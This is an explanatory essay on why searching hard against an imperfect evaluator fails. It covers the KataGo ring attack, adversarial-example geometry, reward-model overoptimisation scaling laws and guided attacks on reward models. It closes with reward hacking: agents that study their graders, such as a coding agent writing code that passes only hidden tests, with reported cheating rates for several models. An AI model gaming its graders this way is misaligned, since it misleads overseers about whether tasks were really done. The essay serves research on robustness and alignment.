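*ResTNet* (2024) describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. The network played better than a similar convolutional one and greatly reduced the ring attack's success rate from about 70%. Tseng and colleagues call it more robust but still vulnerable. The newest KataGo version they attacked dates from May 2024, and the KataGo project had already begun releasing a larger and stronger network, so their win rates may not apply to current versions.

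### Why KataGo's own search usually works

In ordinary games, more search makes KataGo stronger. Wang and colleagues found that its rating rose steadily each time the number of visits doubled. This is the opposite of overoptimisation, in which stronger selection raises the evaluator's score while true quality falls. The result is surprising because KataGo's search looks for high scores, so it might be expected to find the same gross errors in the value network that an opponent can find.

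Self-play explains much of the difference. Suppose the network gives a type of position an 80% chance of winning, but KataGo actually wins from it only 40% of the time. The search steers towards these positions because they look good, so they appear often in the training games, and KataGo loses most of those games. If $q$ is the actual win rate and $v$ is the network's estimate, the average training loss for that estimate is

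$$-q\log v-(1-q)\log(1-v)$$

This loss is smallest when $v=q$. With $q=0.4$, it is about 1.05 at $v=0.8$ and 0.67 at $v=0.4$, so training pushes an estimate of 0.8 down. When the search exploits an error in the estimates, it therefore tends to produce data that correct that error.

The search also has some protection against the network's errors during a game. Because $V(c)$ is an average, one badly overrated position among a thousand has little effect. The search also examines the opponent's best replies before choosing a move. When a line of play reaches the end of the game, the search uses the real result instead of the network's estimate.

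These protections are weak against the ring. The network may overrate every position that contains it in the same way, so averaging does not remove the error. The search also uses this network to choose the opponent's replies, so it may miss that attacking the ring is worthwhile. Self-play has a similar limit, because $q$ is KataGo's win rate against itself. If both copies rate a ring as safe, neither is likely to attack it, and the ring survives only because it was not attacked. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely remaining cause of the weakness, since a program that plays only against its equal may never explore strategies that would expose its mistakes.

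Wang and colleagues' adversary did explore them. It also had the advantage of training against fixed KataGo networks, which could not learn from their losses. During self-play, the network changes as the search finds its errors. The adversary played about a million games and kept whatever worked.

### Which of these conditions would hold for real-world plans

An AI that judges plans could have some of KataGo's advantages. It could look several steps ahead, compare many possible outcomes and learn from plans that went badly. For some tasks, it could also check the result almost as reliably as in Go. A proof checker can verify whether a mathematical argument is valid, and tests can show whether a program meets their requirements, though a program may pass incomplete tests and still be wrong.

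Most real-world plans have no true final score. A hospital can measure how many patients survive under a new policy, and the AI could use that number to improve its forecasts. But neither the number nor any rulebook determines how to weigh survival against privacy or cost. If the AI's evaluator had the wrong priorities, accurate information about the consequences would not be enough to correct them.

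The AI would also have far fewer chances to learn by trial and error. KataGo's 2022 version had learned from about 57 million games, and losing one did no harm. Nobody can test millions of economic policies on a real country, and some mistakes would be irreversible. Simulations would help, but the rules of Go determine exactly what position follows each move, while a simulation of a society would have errors. A search could select a plan because the simulation was wrong about its effects, even if the evaluator judged the predicted effects correctly.

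An AI could use a second system to look for flaws in its plans, much as an opponent does in Go. The KataGo case suggests that a copy of the same AI would be a poor choice, because it could miss the same flaws. A critic trained specifically to find errors would be better, provided that someone could tell when it was right, as in Go, where winning the game shows that the adversary has found a real flaw.

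Much would therefore depend on whether the evaluator keeps learning from reliable judgements of the options the search finds. If developers train it on human judgements, freeze it and then search hard for options it scores highly, it does not get the correction that KataGo gets from self-play. Further training would help only if the new judgements came from outside the evaluator, because an AI that labelled its own plans with its existing scores would just confirm its mistakes.

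## Why a low average error does not bound the worst case

An evaluator that is almost always right can still lead a search to a bad option. The search may examine so many options that it hits an error by chance, or it may use information about the evaluator to move towards one. Lowering the average error helps a great deal in the first case but very little in the second.

### Finding errors by chance

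Suppose an AI generates $N$ independent options, and its evaluator misjudges a proportion $p$ of such options. As with leaks in a model's reasoning, the chance of at least one error is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If $p$ is one in a million and $N$ is one million, this probability is about 63%. Cutting $p$ tenfold lowers it to about 9.5%. It depends almost entirely on the product $Np$, so an evaluator with a tenth of the error rate allows a search ten times as large at the same risk.

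An error in rating an option does harm only if the AI selects that option. If the evaluator underrates a good option, the AI may miss an opportunity, and if it slightly overrates a poor one, a better option may still win. Let $s$ be the proportion of errors in which a bad option outscores every good option in the set. If we treat $s$ as fixed, the chance of a bad choice is about $1-(1-ps)^N$. With the original figures and $s$ at one in ten, this chance is again 9.5%.

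In practice $s$ changes with the size of the search. A larger search also finds options that really are better, which are harder for an error to outscore. These good options may keep scoring highest if the evaluator never overrates anything by much, but if it overrates a few options enormously, the search will choose one of them as soon as it finds one.

Very low error rates are also hard to confirm. To be 95% confident that $p$ is below one in a million, developers would need about three million independent tests without an error.

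### Moving towards an error

For a search with a direction, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start with the simplest case, a classifier with a flat boundary between its right and wrong answers. Take a picture that the classifier gets right and add Gaussian noise, which means adding to each pixel value a random number with standard deviation $\sigma$. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can push the picture across it. That part is a single random number with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixel values the picture has. If the boundary is at distance $d$, the error rate on noisy copies is $\mu=\Phi(-d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ gives the area under the bell curve to the left of a point. For error rates below 50%, the distance to the nearest error is therefore

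$$d=\sigma\,|\Phi^{-1}(\mu)|$$

An error rate of 1% puts the nearest error 2.33σ away. Cutting the error rate 10,000-fold, to one in a million, only about doubles that distance, to 4.75σ. Reaching 10σ would take an error rate of about one in $10^{23}$.

All these distances are tiny compared with the noise. A standard ImageNet input has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values. Adding noise to every value typically moves the input a distance of $\sigma\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 388σ. So a classifier that withstands 99% of random changes of size 388σ fails on a chosen change of size 2.33σ.

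A low average error does not bound the worst case because random changes mostly cancel out, while an attacker can choose changes that add up. If a classifier sums 150,528 pixel values with equal weight and each value moves up or down by one unit at random, the total typically moves by about 388 units. If every value moves in the harmful direction, the total moves by 150,528. At an error rate of one in a million, an attacker using random noise would need about a million attempts on average, but if the boundary is flat, an attacker who knows its gradient needs only one step.

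Real networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the formula holds for several image classifiers. For each picture, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. For most pictures, the distance to the error they found was close to the prediction, but the prediction can be rough. For a photograph of a panda, the formula predicted that the nearest image misclassified as a miniature poodle would be at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. When any wrong label counted, it found an error at 0.024.

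### Boundaries of any shape

Ford and colleagues also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for every classifier. If a classifier gets a proportion $\mu$ of noisy copies wrong, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within $\sigma|\Phi^{-1}(\mu)|$ of an error. The median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error reaches this limit when the boundary is flat and is smaller for any other shape.

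The theorem limits how far a typical noisy copy can be from an error, but not how far the original picture can be. A classifier that is wrong only on pictures more than 389.6σ from the original misclassifies about 1% of noisy copies. The typical noisy copy is only 1.6σ from an error, as the theorem requires, but the original is 389.6σ from one. For clean pictures, the measured resemblance to the flat case is strong evidence but not a proof.

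If that resemblance continues, clean pictures would be safe only if random noise caused almost no errors. Ford and colleagues calculate that for noise with $\sigma=0.6$, the error rate would have to be below one in $10^{15}$ for the nearest error to be more than 5 units away. Methods at the time were far from this rate. A network they trained on noisy CIFAR-10 pictures classified 99.9% of its training pictures correctly but only 77.5% of new ones at the same noise level.

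One clear exception was an adversarially trained model for recognising handwritten digits. It resisted small changes well, but under heavy Gaussian noise it scored 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary model. It had apparently learned to start by turning each pixel black or white, which makes its decision boundary far from flat.

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018, originally titled *Adversarial Spheres*) shows the same geometry in an artificial task. The model has to tell whether a point lies on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3, both in 500 dimensions. One network made no errors on 20 million random points. An attack restricted to the sphere still found errors, on average 0.18 from a random starting point. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

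For any model of this task, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\mu$ is the error rate on the inner sphere and $n$ is the number of dimensions. At an error rate of one in ten million, this gives about 0.23. A network with 29 million parameters followed nearly the same relationship as a much simpler one, so extra size did not help at a given error rate.

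A network whose boundary was an ellipsoid could therefore solve the task exactly, and it did so after training on 50 million points. After training on only one million, it also made no errors on 20 million random points, but its boundary was in the wrong place along most of the 500 axes. When the same type of network started from a perfect solution and continued training, its average loss kept falling while its worst-case loss rose, and within 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again.

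On the spheres, a model can become much more robust only by making fewer errors. Real images leave more room to improve robustness at a given error rate. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors covering 1% of handwritten digits, with an average distance to the nearest error of 6.59. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance was only 1.3. Something other than this geometric limit made the network fragile, so it could become more robust without becoming more accurate, as the adversarially retrained CLIP model did.

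*Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) gives a method for turning a classifier with low average error into one with a limited guarantee of robustness. In the sphere task, that guarantee covers smaller changes to the input than the best possible classifier could withstand.

### Predictive but fragile features

One candidate for the extra fragility is that networks rely on patterns that really do predict the answer but that an attacker can easily reverse. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any number $f(x)$ computed from the input. With two categories, labelled $y=1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful but fragile if

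$$\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]>0\quad\text{but}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]<0$$

The feature tends to agree with the right answer on ordinary inputs, and tends to disagree with it after the most damaging allowed change.

They tested the idea by training a network on pictures that looked mislabelled. They altered each picture imperceptibly until an ordinary network gave a randomly chosen answer, then used that answer as the label. A picture that was plainly a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures scored 63.3% on normal CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a harder version, they gave each category its own fixed wrong label, so anything a person could see pointed to the wrong answer. A network trained on these pictures still scored 43.7%. The invisible changes must have contained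 information useful for recognising real photographs.

On this account, ordinary training does not discourage a larger model from using fragile features, and the model may learn to use them better. This fits the controlled experiments, in which increasing model size improved robustness unreliably without adversarial training and more reliably with it. An evaluator of plans could have the same problem. If confident, well-organised proposals usually turn out to be good, the evaluator may learn to reward confidence and organisation, and a search for high-scoring plans can add both without improving the plan.

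The experiment has held up better than its interpretation. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that researchers who doubted the findings went on to replicate and extend them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that a truly useful feature should also help under other training methods, and proposes measuring usefulness that way. Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples have other causes.

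Removing one kind of unreliable feature can also increase reliance on another. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, tested twenty adversarially trained classifiers and found that they relied on the background of a picture more than ordinary classifiers did. An attacker who can change a picture only by a fixed total amount has to spread that change more thinly when a model uses more cues, so training against such an attacker can teach the model to use cues that have nothing to do with the object. The model then does worse when backgrounds change, so training for the worst case within a narrow set of changes can reduce average-case robustness to a natural shift.

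### A possible conflict with accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. One feature, which an attacker cannot easily change, gives the right answer 95% of the time. Many other features are each very slightly correlated with the right answer.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with an average of 0.03 in the direction of the right answer and a standard deviation of 1. Each feature is almost useless alone, but their mean has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it points the right way 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 changes the average from 0.03 to −0.03, and the mean is then right only 0.1% of the time. More generally, any classifier with ordinary accuracy $1-\delta$ on this task has accuracy under attack of at most $19\delta$,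 so a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy is right at most 19% of the time under attack.

Unlimited data would not help, because the conflict is in the task itself. If real tasks were like this, scaling up ordinary training would eventually make the worst case worse. Some early results suggested this might be happening. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that smaller changes to an image tended to be enough to fool the more accurate ones.

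Later work is evidence against an unavoidable conflict between accuracy and robustness, at least on the usual image tests. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance between pictures from different categories. In CIFAR-10, the smallest distance was about seven times the most that the standard attack may change each pixel value. A classifier that knew every possible member of each category could choose the nearest category and never fail under such an attack. Yang and colleagues attribute the observed trade-off to current training methods.

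Their measurements cover existing pictures but not the altered ones in between. Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks within the same limit can make a picture unrecognisable, so perfect accuracy under attack may be impossible after all. Even so, their best model scored higher than earlier models both with and without an attack, which would be surprising if ordinary accuracy and robustness were strongly opposed.

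### More data and larger models

Two other theories are more favourable to scale. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), the task is to separate two overlapping clouds of points in $n$ dimensions. One example is enough to learn a classifier with 1% ordinary error. If an attacker may change every coordinate by a small fixed amount, any learning method needs $\sqrt{n}$ times as many examples, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so $\sqrt{n}$ is about 55.

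How much extra data robustness requires depends on the kind of data. In a second task, where every input value is either 1 or −1, a classifier that first rounds its inputs needs no extra data to be robust. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, which may explain why robustness came so much earlier for them.

Schmidt and colleagues also adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10. It learned to classify the attacked training pictures correctly but got only 47% of attacked test pictures right, which suggests that it had too little data. The later record of 73.71% used far more pictures, which fits the theory, though the models and attacks also differed. The theory fits ordinary training less well. In the two-cloud task, averaging enough unattacked examples is sufficient to produce a robust classifier, but CLIP had almost no accuracy under attack despite its enormous training set.

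Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, reach a similar conclusion about model size. They measure smoothness with the Lipschitz constant $L$, the most that a model's output can change per unit of change in its input. For a model with $W$ parameters that fits $m$ noisy training examples in $n$ dimensions more closely than the noise should allow, the constant must be at least about

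$$L\gtrsim\sqrt{\frac{mn}{W}}$$

leaving out logarithmic factors and the amount of noise.

The proof uses the fact that a smooth function rarely fits random answers. In many dimensions, a smooth function gives nearly the same output almost everywhere, so the chance that any particular one fits all the examples is at most about $e^{-mn/L^2}$. A model with $W$ parameters can represent roughly $e^W$ distinct functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if $W$ is at least about $mn/L^2$, which rearranges to the formula above.

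A model with one parameter per example can therefore fit the data, but its Lipschitz constant must be around $\sqrt{n}$. A smooth fit needs about $n$ times as many parameters, which agrees with Christiano's guess that full robustness takes a bigger model. However, a huge model may still learn a jagged function.

Bubeck and Sellke estimate that robust ImageNet models need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, though they call this highly speculative. AdvXL, with about a billion, reached 71% accuracy under attack, so a good deal of robustness is possible below that size, but this is not full robustness and doesn't test the estimate. The theorem also doesn't apply if a developer stops training before the model fits the noise. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) relaxes the conditions on the data, and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers further cases,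 including examples that depend on one another, but neither shows that the necessary condition is also sufficient.

### Distances and right answers for plans

Almost all of these results depend on a measure of distance between inputs. For pictures, researchers add up the changes in pixel values or take the largest change. Tsipras and colleagues note that the right set of allowed changes depends on the domain. Ilyas and colleagues show in a simple model that vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the distance people choose and the one implied by the data.

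There is no obvious way to measure the distance between two plans. Counting changed characters would put "give the patient 5 mg" next to "give the patient 50 mg", while two descriptions of the same treatment could be far apart. Researchers could measure distance in the AI's own representation of plans, but an AI that misunderstood two plans might wrongly place them close together. Without a suitable distance, neither 2.33σ nor a number of dimensions has any meaning for plans.

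The cancellation argument carries over better. If an evaluator adds up thousands of weak indicators that a plan is good, a search that improves all of them slightly can raise the score far more than random variation would. The search only needs a way to change the indicators together, however far apart the plans are.

The theorems also assume that every input has a right answer. Ford and colleagues assume that a noisy picture keeps the label of the original, and most attack tests assume that a slightly altered picture does too. This assumption can fail even for pictures. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment in which Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo altered pictures to change the answers of adversarially trained models. The changes had a size of up to 30, on a scale where two ImageNet pictures typically differ by about 130. People who saw the altered pictures for up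 to 0.8 seconds often changed their answers too, but random changes of the same size had no effect on them. Human judgement is evidently also sensitive to small changes in particular directions, so asking people for the right answer would not always settle whether the model had made an error.

For a plan with a clear goal, such as a design for a bridge that must carry a given load, an error is easy to define, and the chance calculation applies even without a distance. People may disagree about whether a high score for a new political institution or way of life is a mistake. If they do, even $p$, the proportion of options that the evaluator misjudges, has no agreed value.

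## Experiments in which a system searches against a measure of success

In most of the attacks described so far, an outsider looks for inputs that make a model fail. An AI that ranks its own plans would both produce the options and choose among them. In some language-model experiments with this structure, a model writes many answers, a reward model scores them, and the experimenters keep or reinforce the highest-scoring ones. They then check whether the answers have really improved. These experiments come closest to the question about values, although the options are mostly short texts rather than plans that would change the world.

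### A judge that is right by definition

Checking whether answers have improved normally takes many human judgements, which are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. Each smaller model was a proxy, an imperfect substitute for the gold model, just as an ordinary reward model is for people.

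A language model then searched for answers that the proxy scored highly. In best-of-n selection, the model wrote n answers to a question, and the one with the highest proxy score was selected. In reinforcement learning, training adjusted the model step by step to make high-scoring answers more likely. Under both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

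One question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Among a hundred, it scored an answer about a tornado highest, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. Among 30,000, the top answer was a long-winded description of a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, slightly above the sponge. So the gold model makes mistakes too, and the experiment cannot detect them because it counts the gold score as correct. Results for single questions are also erratic, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions.

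### How far the search has moved

To compare searches of different strengths, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much a probability distribution has changed:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_x \pi(x)\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

Here $\pi_0(x)$ is the probability that the original model gives answer $x$, and $\pi(x)$ is the probability after selection or training. If nothing has changed, the divergence is zero. If the new system gives only 1% of the original answers, each a hundred times as often as before, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

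For best-of-n selection, the divergence follows from n alone. Rank all possible answers by proxy score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. An ordinary answer is equally likely to fall at any rank $u$, while the best of n has the probability density $nu^{n-1}$. Putting this into the definition gives

$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\!\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

For the best of 1,000 answers, this is 6.908 − 0.999, or about 5.9 nats. For the best of 60,000, it is about 10 nats, so sampling sixty times as many answers adds only about four nats.

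With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the average gain in gold score over the original model:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ reflects how much the search helps at first, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000 and found that it predicted the gold score well. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to $d=0$, where its slope is infinite.

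The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, $\alpha-2\beta d$, is zero, at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and the gain there is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. For illustration, if $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the peak is at $d=2.5$, or 6.25 nats, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. The gain there is 1.25 standard deviations of the gold score. At $d=5$, or about 200 billion answers, the gain is back to zero. With a proxy for which $\beta$ is 0.1, the same search of 200 billion answers would reach the peak, where the gain is 2.5 standard deviations.

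For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, so its position is very sensitive to $\beta$. With $\alpha=1$, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from $d=2.7$ to $d=4.5$.

KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, because reinforcement learning uses far more of it for the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

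### Larger reward models and more data

In these experiments, larger reward models held up better under the search. As the reward model grew, $\beta$ fell smoothly, roughly logarithmically with its parameter count, so the peak came later and was higher. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly changed with size, so almost all the benefit came from the fall in $\beta$. Gao and colleagues interpret this fall as an improvement in robustness. Because it happened without any adversarial training, it is some of the best evidence that scale alone can help when a system searches for high scores.

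On a logarithmic trend, each tenfold increase in the proxy's size lowers $\beta$ by about the same amount, so each further reduction of that amount requires a proxy ten times larger. The trend can't continue indefinitely, because $\beta$ would reach zero and the proxy would never mislead a search. The largest proxy had 3 billion parameters, which is too small to tell where the trend flattens.

More data also helped above a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference, but training on 8,000 different comparisons gave much better results. There was also weak evidence that reward models with the same average error on held-out comparisons withstand a search equally well, whatever their size. If that held generally, developers could predict an evaluator's behaviour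 under search from its average-case performance.

The size of the model writing the answers mattered less than one might expect. A model with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from the search, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. A comparison of only two sizes is weak evidence about what a much more capable searcher would do.

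Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked at data more closely. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For each amount of data, they found the best average gold score that best-of-n selection could reach with up to 8,192 answers. Their theory gives an upper limit on the gain:

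$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

$K$ is the KL divergence the search may use, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is the spread in the true quality of answers, and $p$ is the share of all answers relevant to a given question. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so once a search has used up the available information about what people prefer, more searching cannot raise the limit. If $p$ is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit set by the data term by only about 38%.

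The theorem assumes that comparisons give no information about answers outside the data, but real reward models do generalise to new answers. The measured gains still grew about as slowly as the theory predicts. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\ln M}$ accounted for 99.2% of the variation and one based on $\ln M$ accounted for 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain. Growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted far worse.

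Overoptimisation also occurs in some newer methods that train a language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length.

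### Why the true score falls

Random noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall by itself. Write the proxy's score as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is an option's true quality and $X$ is the proxy's error. If the two are independent and both follow bell curves centred on zero, the expected quality of an option with score $u$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid U=u]=u\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

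If quality and error vary equally, only half of any increase in the score comes from better quality, but a higher score still means a better option on average.

Gao and colleagues think most of the fall has another cause, similar to the reliance on fragile features described earlier. A feature such as length may correlate with quality in the training data but stop correlating with it when the search pushes the feature further.

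#### When a few errors are enormous

Developers often penalise KL divergence from the original model during reinforcement learning, to keep the trained model within the range where the reward model is accurate. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty worked much like stopping training early and did not improve the best gold score available at a given divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a limit on KL divergence can also fail completely. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

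The proof concerns errors with a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error larger than $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential curve as $t$ grows. Suppose this probability is $1/t^3$, and a model changes its behaviour so that such errors occur with probability $10/t$ instead. Each of them adds at least $t$ to the score, so together they raise the average by at least 10. The KL divergence is only about

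$$\frac{10}{t}\ln\frac{10/t}{1/t^3}=\frac{10}{t}\ln(10\,t^2)$$

The divergence is 0.16 nats for $t$ = 1,000 and 0.0003 nats for $t$ = 1,000,000. In the second case, the model gives an answer with a vastly inflated score once in 100,000 attempts and otherwise behaves almost as before. Its average score rises sharply, but its answers are no better. If the scores followed a bell curve, a divergence of 0.0003 nats could raise the average by at most 0.024 standard deviations.

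Kwa and colleagues also prove a much more hopeful result, which implies that strong search is not harmful in itself. If quality and error are independent and both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty makes the true quality of the chosen options grow without limit.

Independence is a strict condition, however, and errors that average zero at every level of quality may not meet it. In an example adapted from theirs, quality follows a bell curve. The proxy makes no errors on options more than one standard deviation from average quality. On the rest, its errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 2. To reach a score of 10, an excellent option needs a true quality of 10 standard deviations, while a middling one needs an error of only about 5 standard deviations, which is far more common. However long a search for higher scores continued, it would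 end up with options at most one standard deviation better than average. An evaluator of plans could have this problem if it judged familiar plans accurately and made larger errors, in both directions, on strange ones.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to have light tails. They looked at scores for tens of thousands of texts, some random and some from a chatbot, then used a gradient-guided search to find texts that a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored unusually highly. The search did not find the enormous scores the theorem requires. A chatbot that gave the best text the search found 1% of the time would differ from the original by 13 nats, more than best-of-60,000 selection would produce, but its average score would rise by less than 0.03.

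That is reassuring about those reward models, though no search can cover all of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible texts. It doesn't explain why the gold score fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, since light-tailed, independent errors should not have caused that. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depended on quality, so that the features that earned undeserved scores also made the answers worse. Other evaluators may have heavier tails. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, for example, so an AI rewarded for profit would have a heavy-tailed measure from the start.

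### Evidence from larger reward models

The largest study of how reward models change with size is by Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and used the votes of its users as the measure of preference. The effect of scale varied with the kind of test:

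| Test | Effect of more data and larger models |
|---|---|
| Deceptive answers, such as fluent ones that are off-topic or contain a planted error | Error fell steadily with more data at every model size |
| Questions with a checkable answer, such as mathematics and coding | The 72-billion model improved throughout, the 7-billion model improved on some tests and got worse on others, and the smallest did not improve |
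| Preferences of particular people or of an AI judge | No steady improvement |

Wang and colleagues call the first group adversarial, but these answers were prepared in advance, like the photographs in ImageNet-A, without searching for the weaknesses of these particular models. The results therefore show average-case robustness on difficult inputs, though they suggest that scale removes some errors a search could exploit. Early in training, a model was right 82% of the time when people had preferred the longer of two answers, but only 57% when they had preferred the shorter. With more training, the second figure rose while the first held steady. Larger models also relied less on length.

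The researchers attribute the lack of improvement on the third group partly to differences in taste. Larger models learned to give less weight to length and formatting, while some of the judges still rewarded both. When the researchers corrected for style, the 72-billion-parameter model mostly did better than the 7-billion-parameter one, but more training data still did not help.

They also used the reward models to choose the best of 256 answers, a search of about 4.5 nats. On one test, where an AI judge looked for helpful, relevant and concise answers, the 72-billion-parameter model chose much better than the 7-billion one, and the choices kept improving up to about 10 million training pairs. On another, where the judge simply picked the better answer and tended to favor long ones, the 72-billion model did best after only 600,000 pairs.

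### A search that edits its own best attempts

Best-of-n selection samples each answer independently from the model's normal output. A guided search keeps modifying its most successful attempts, so it can reach texts that the model would almost never produce. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* applied guided searches to reward models. Each search started from a rejected answer and edited it until it outscored the better answer, trying 256 versions at each of up to 512 steps.

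A search that replaced words with plausible alternatives succeeded against an ordinary 3-billion-parameter reward model in 99.3% of cases. It took about 49 steps on average, or roughly 12,500 scored versions, which is fewer than in Gao and colleagues' largest best-of-n experiment. The tests used only prompts where the model had ranked the unedited answers correctly, so ranking them correctly gave almost no protection against the search.

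Of the three reward models mentioned earlier, all trained on 26 million preference pairs, the mid-sized one was generally the most robust, but one attack succeeded more often as the models grew from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. The attack inserted an unrelated sentence, such as an advertisement, into a good answer, and counted as a success if the score rose at all. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and the attack rarely works. In the main experiments, it succeeded only 2.3% of the time against the ordinary 3-billion model. Still, it is a clear example of a weakness that persisted in a larger, more accurate reward model.

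Adversarial training helped more reliably. Training the 3-billion-parameter model on several kinds of attack together cut the success rate of a gradient-guided search from 95% to 65%, and that of the inserted sentences to 0.03%. The word-replacement search still succeeded 97% of the time, but needed about 83 steps instead of 49.

They then used reward models of both kinds to train a chatbot with 8 billion parameters. An AI judge preferred the chatbot trained with the more robust reward model in about 46% of comparisons and the other in 39% to 43%, with the rest tied. The first chatbot had also changed less from the original. The reward model with the strongest adversarial training was slightly worse than the ordinary one on ordinary comparisons, yet it produced the better chatbot. Gao and colleagues' suggestion that average error predicts robustness under search may therefore hold among reward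 models trained in the same way, but average error does not reflect the robustness that adversarial training adds.

### Agents that exploit their graders

In these experiments, selection favoured answers that happened to fool the reward model, though the models did not plan this. An AI agent that carries out long tasks can go further by studying how a program will grade its work and finding a way to pass without doing the job. Researchers call this reward hacking. For example, a coding agent might look for the hidden tests that will check its program and write code that passes only those tests.

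Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among the models it added in November 2026, the rates were 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Cheating rates, like jailbreak rates, vary widely among models of the same generation.

The trend from one generation to the next is much less clear. According to a published summary of the *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, at least 16% of successful runs on tasks that would take eight hours or more involved cheating. This figure is higher than three of Gray Swan's four, but it covers long, difficult tasks and counts only successful runs, which leaves out honest failures. Comparing the two sets of figures would therefore not show whether cheating has become rarer. Testing that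 would require running the same tasks on several generations of models, and the tasks would have to stay hard enough that cheating was still easier than solving them honestly.

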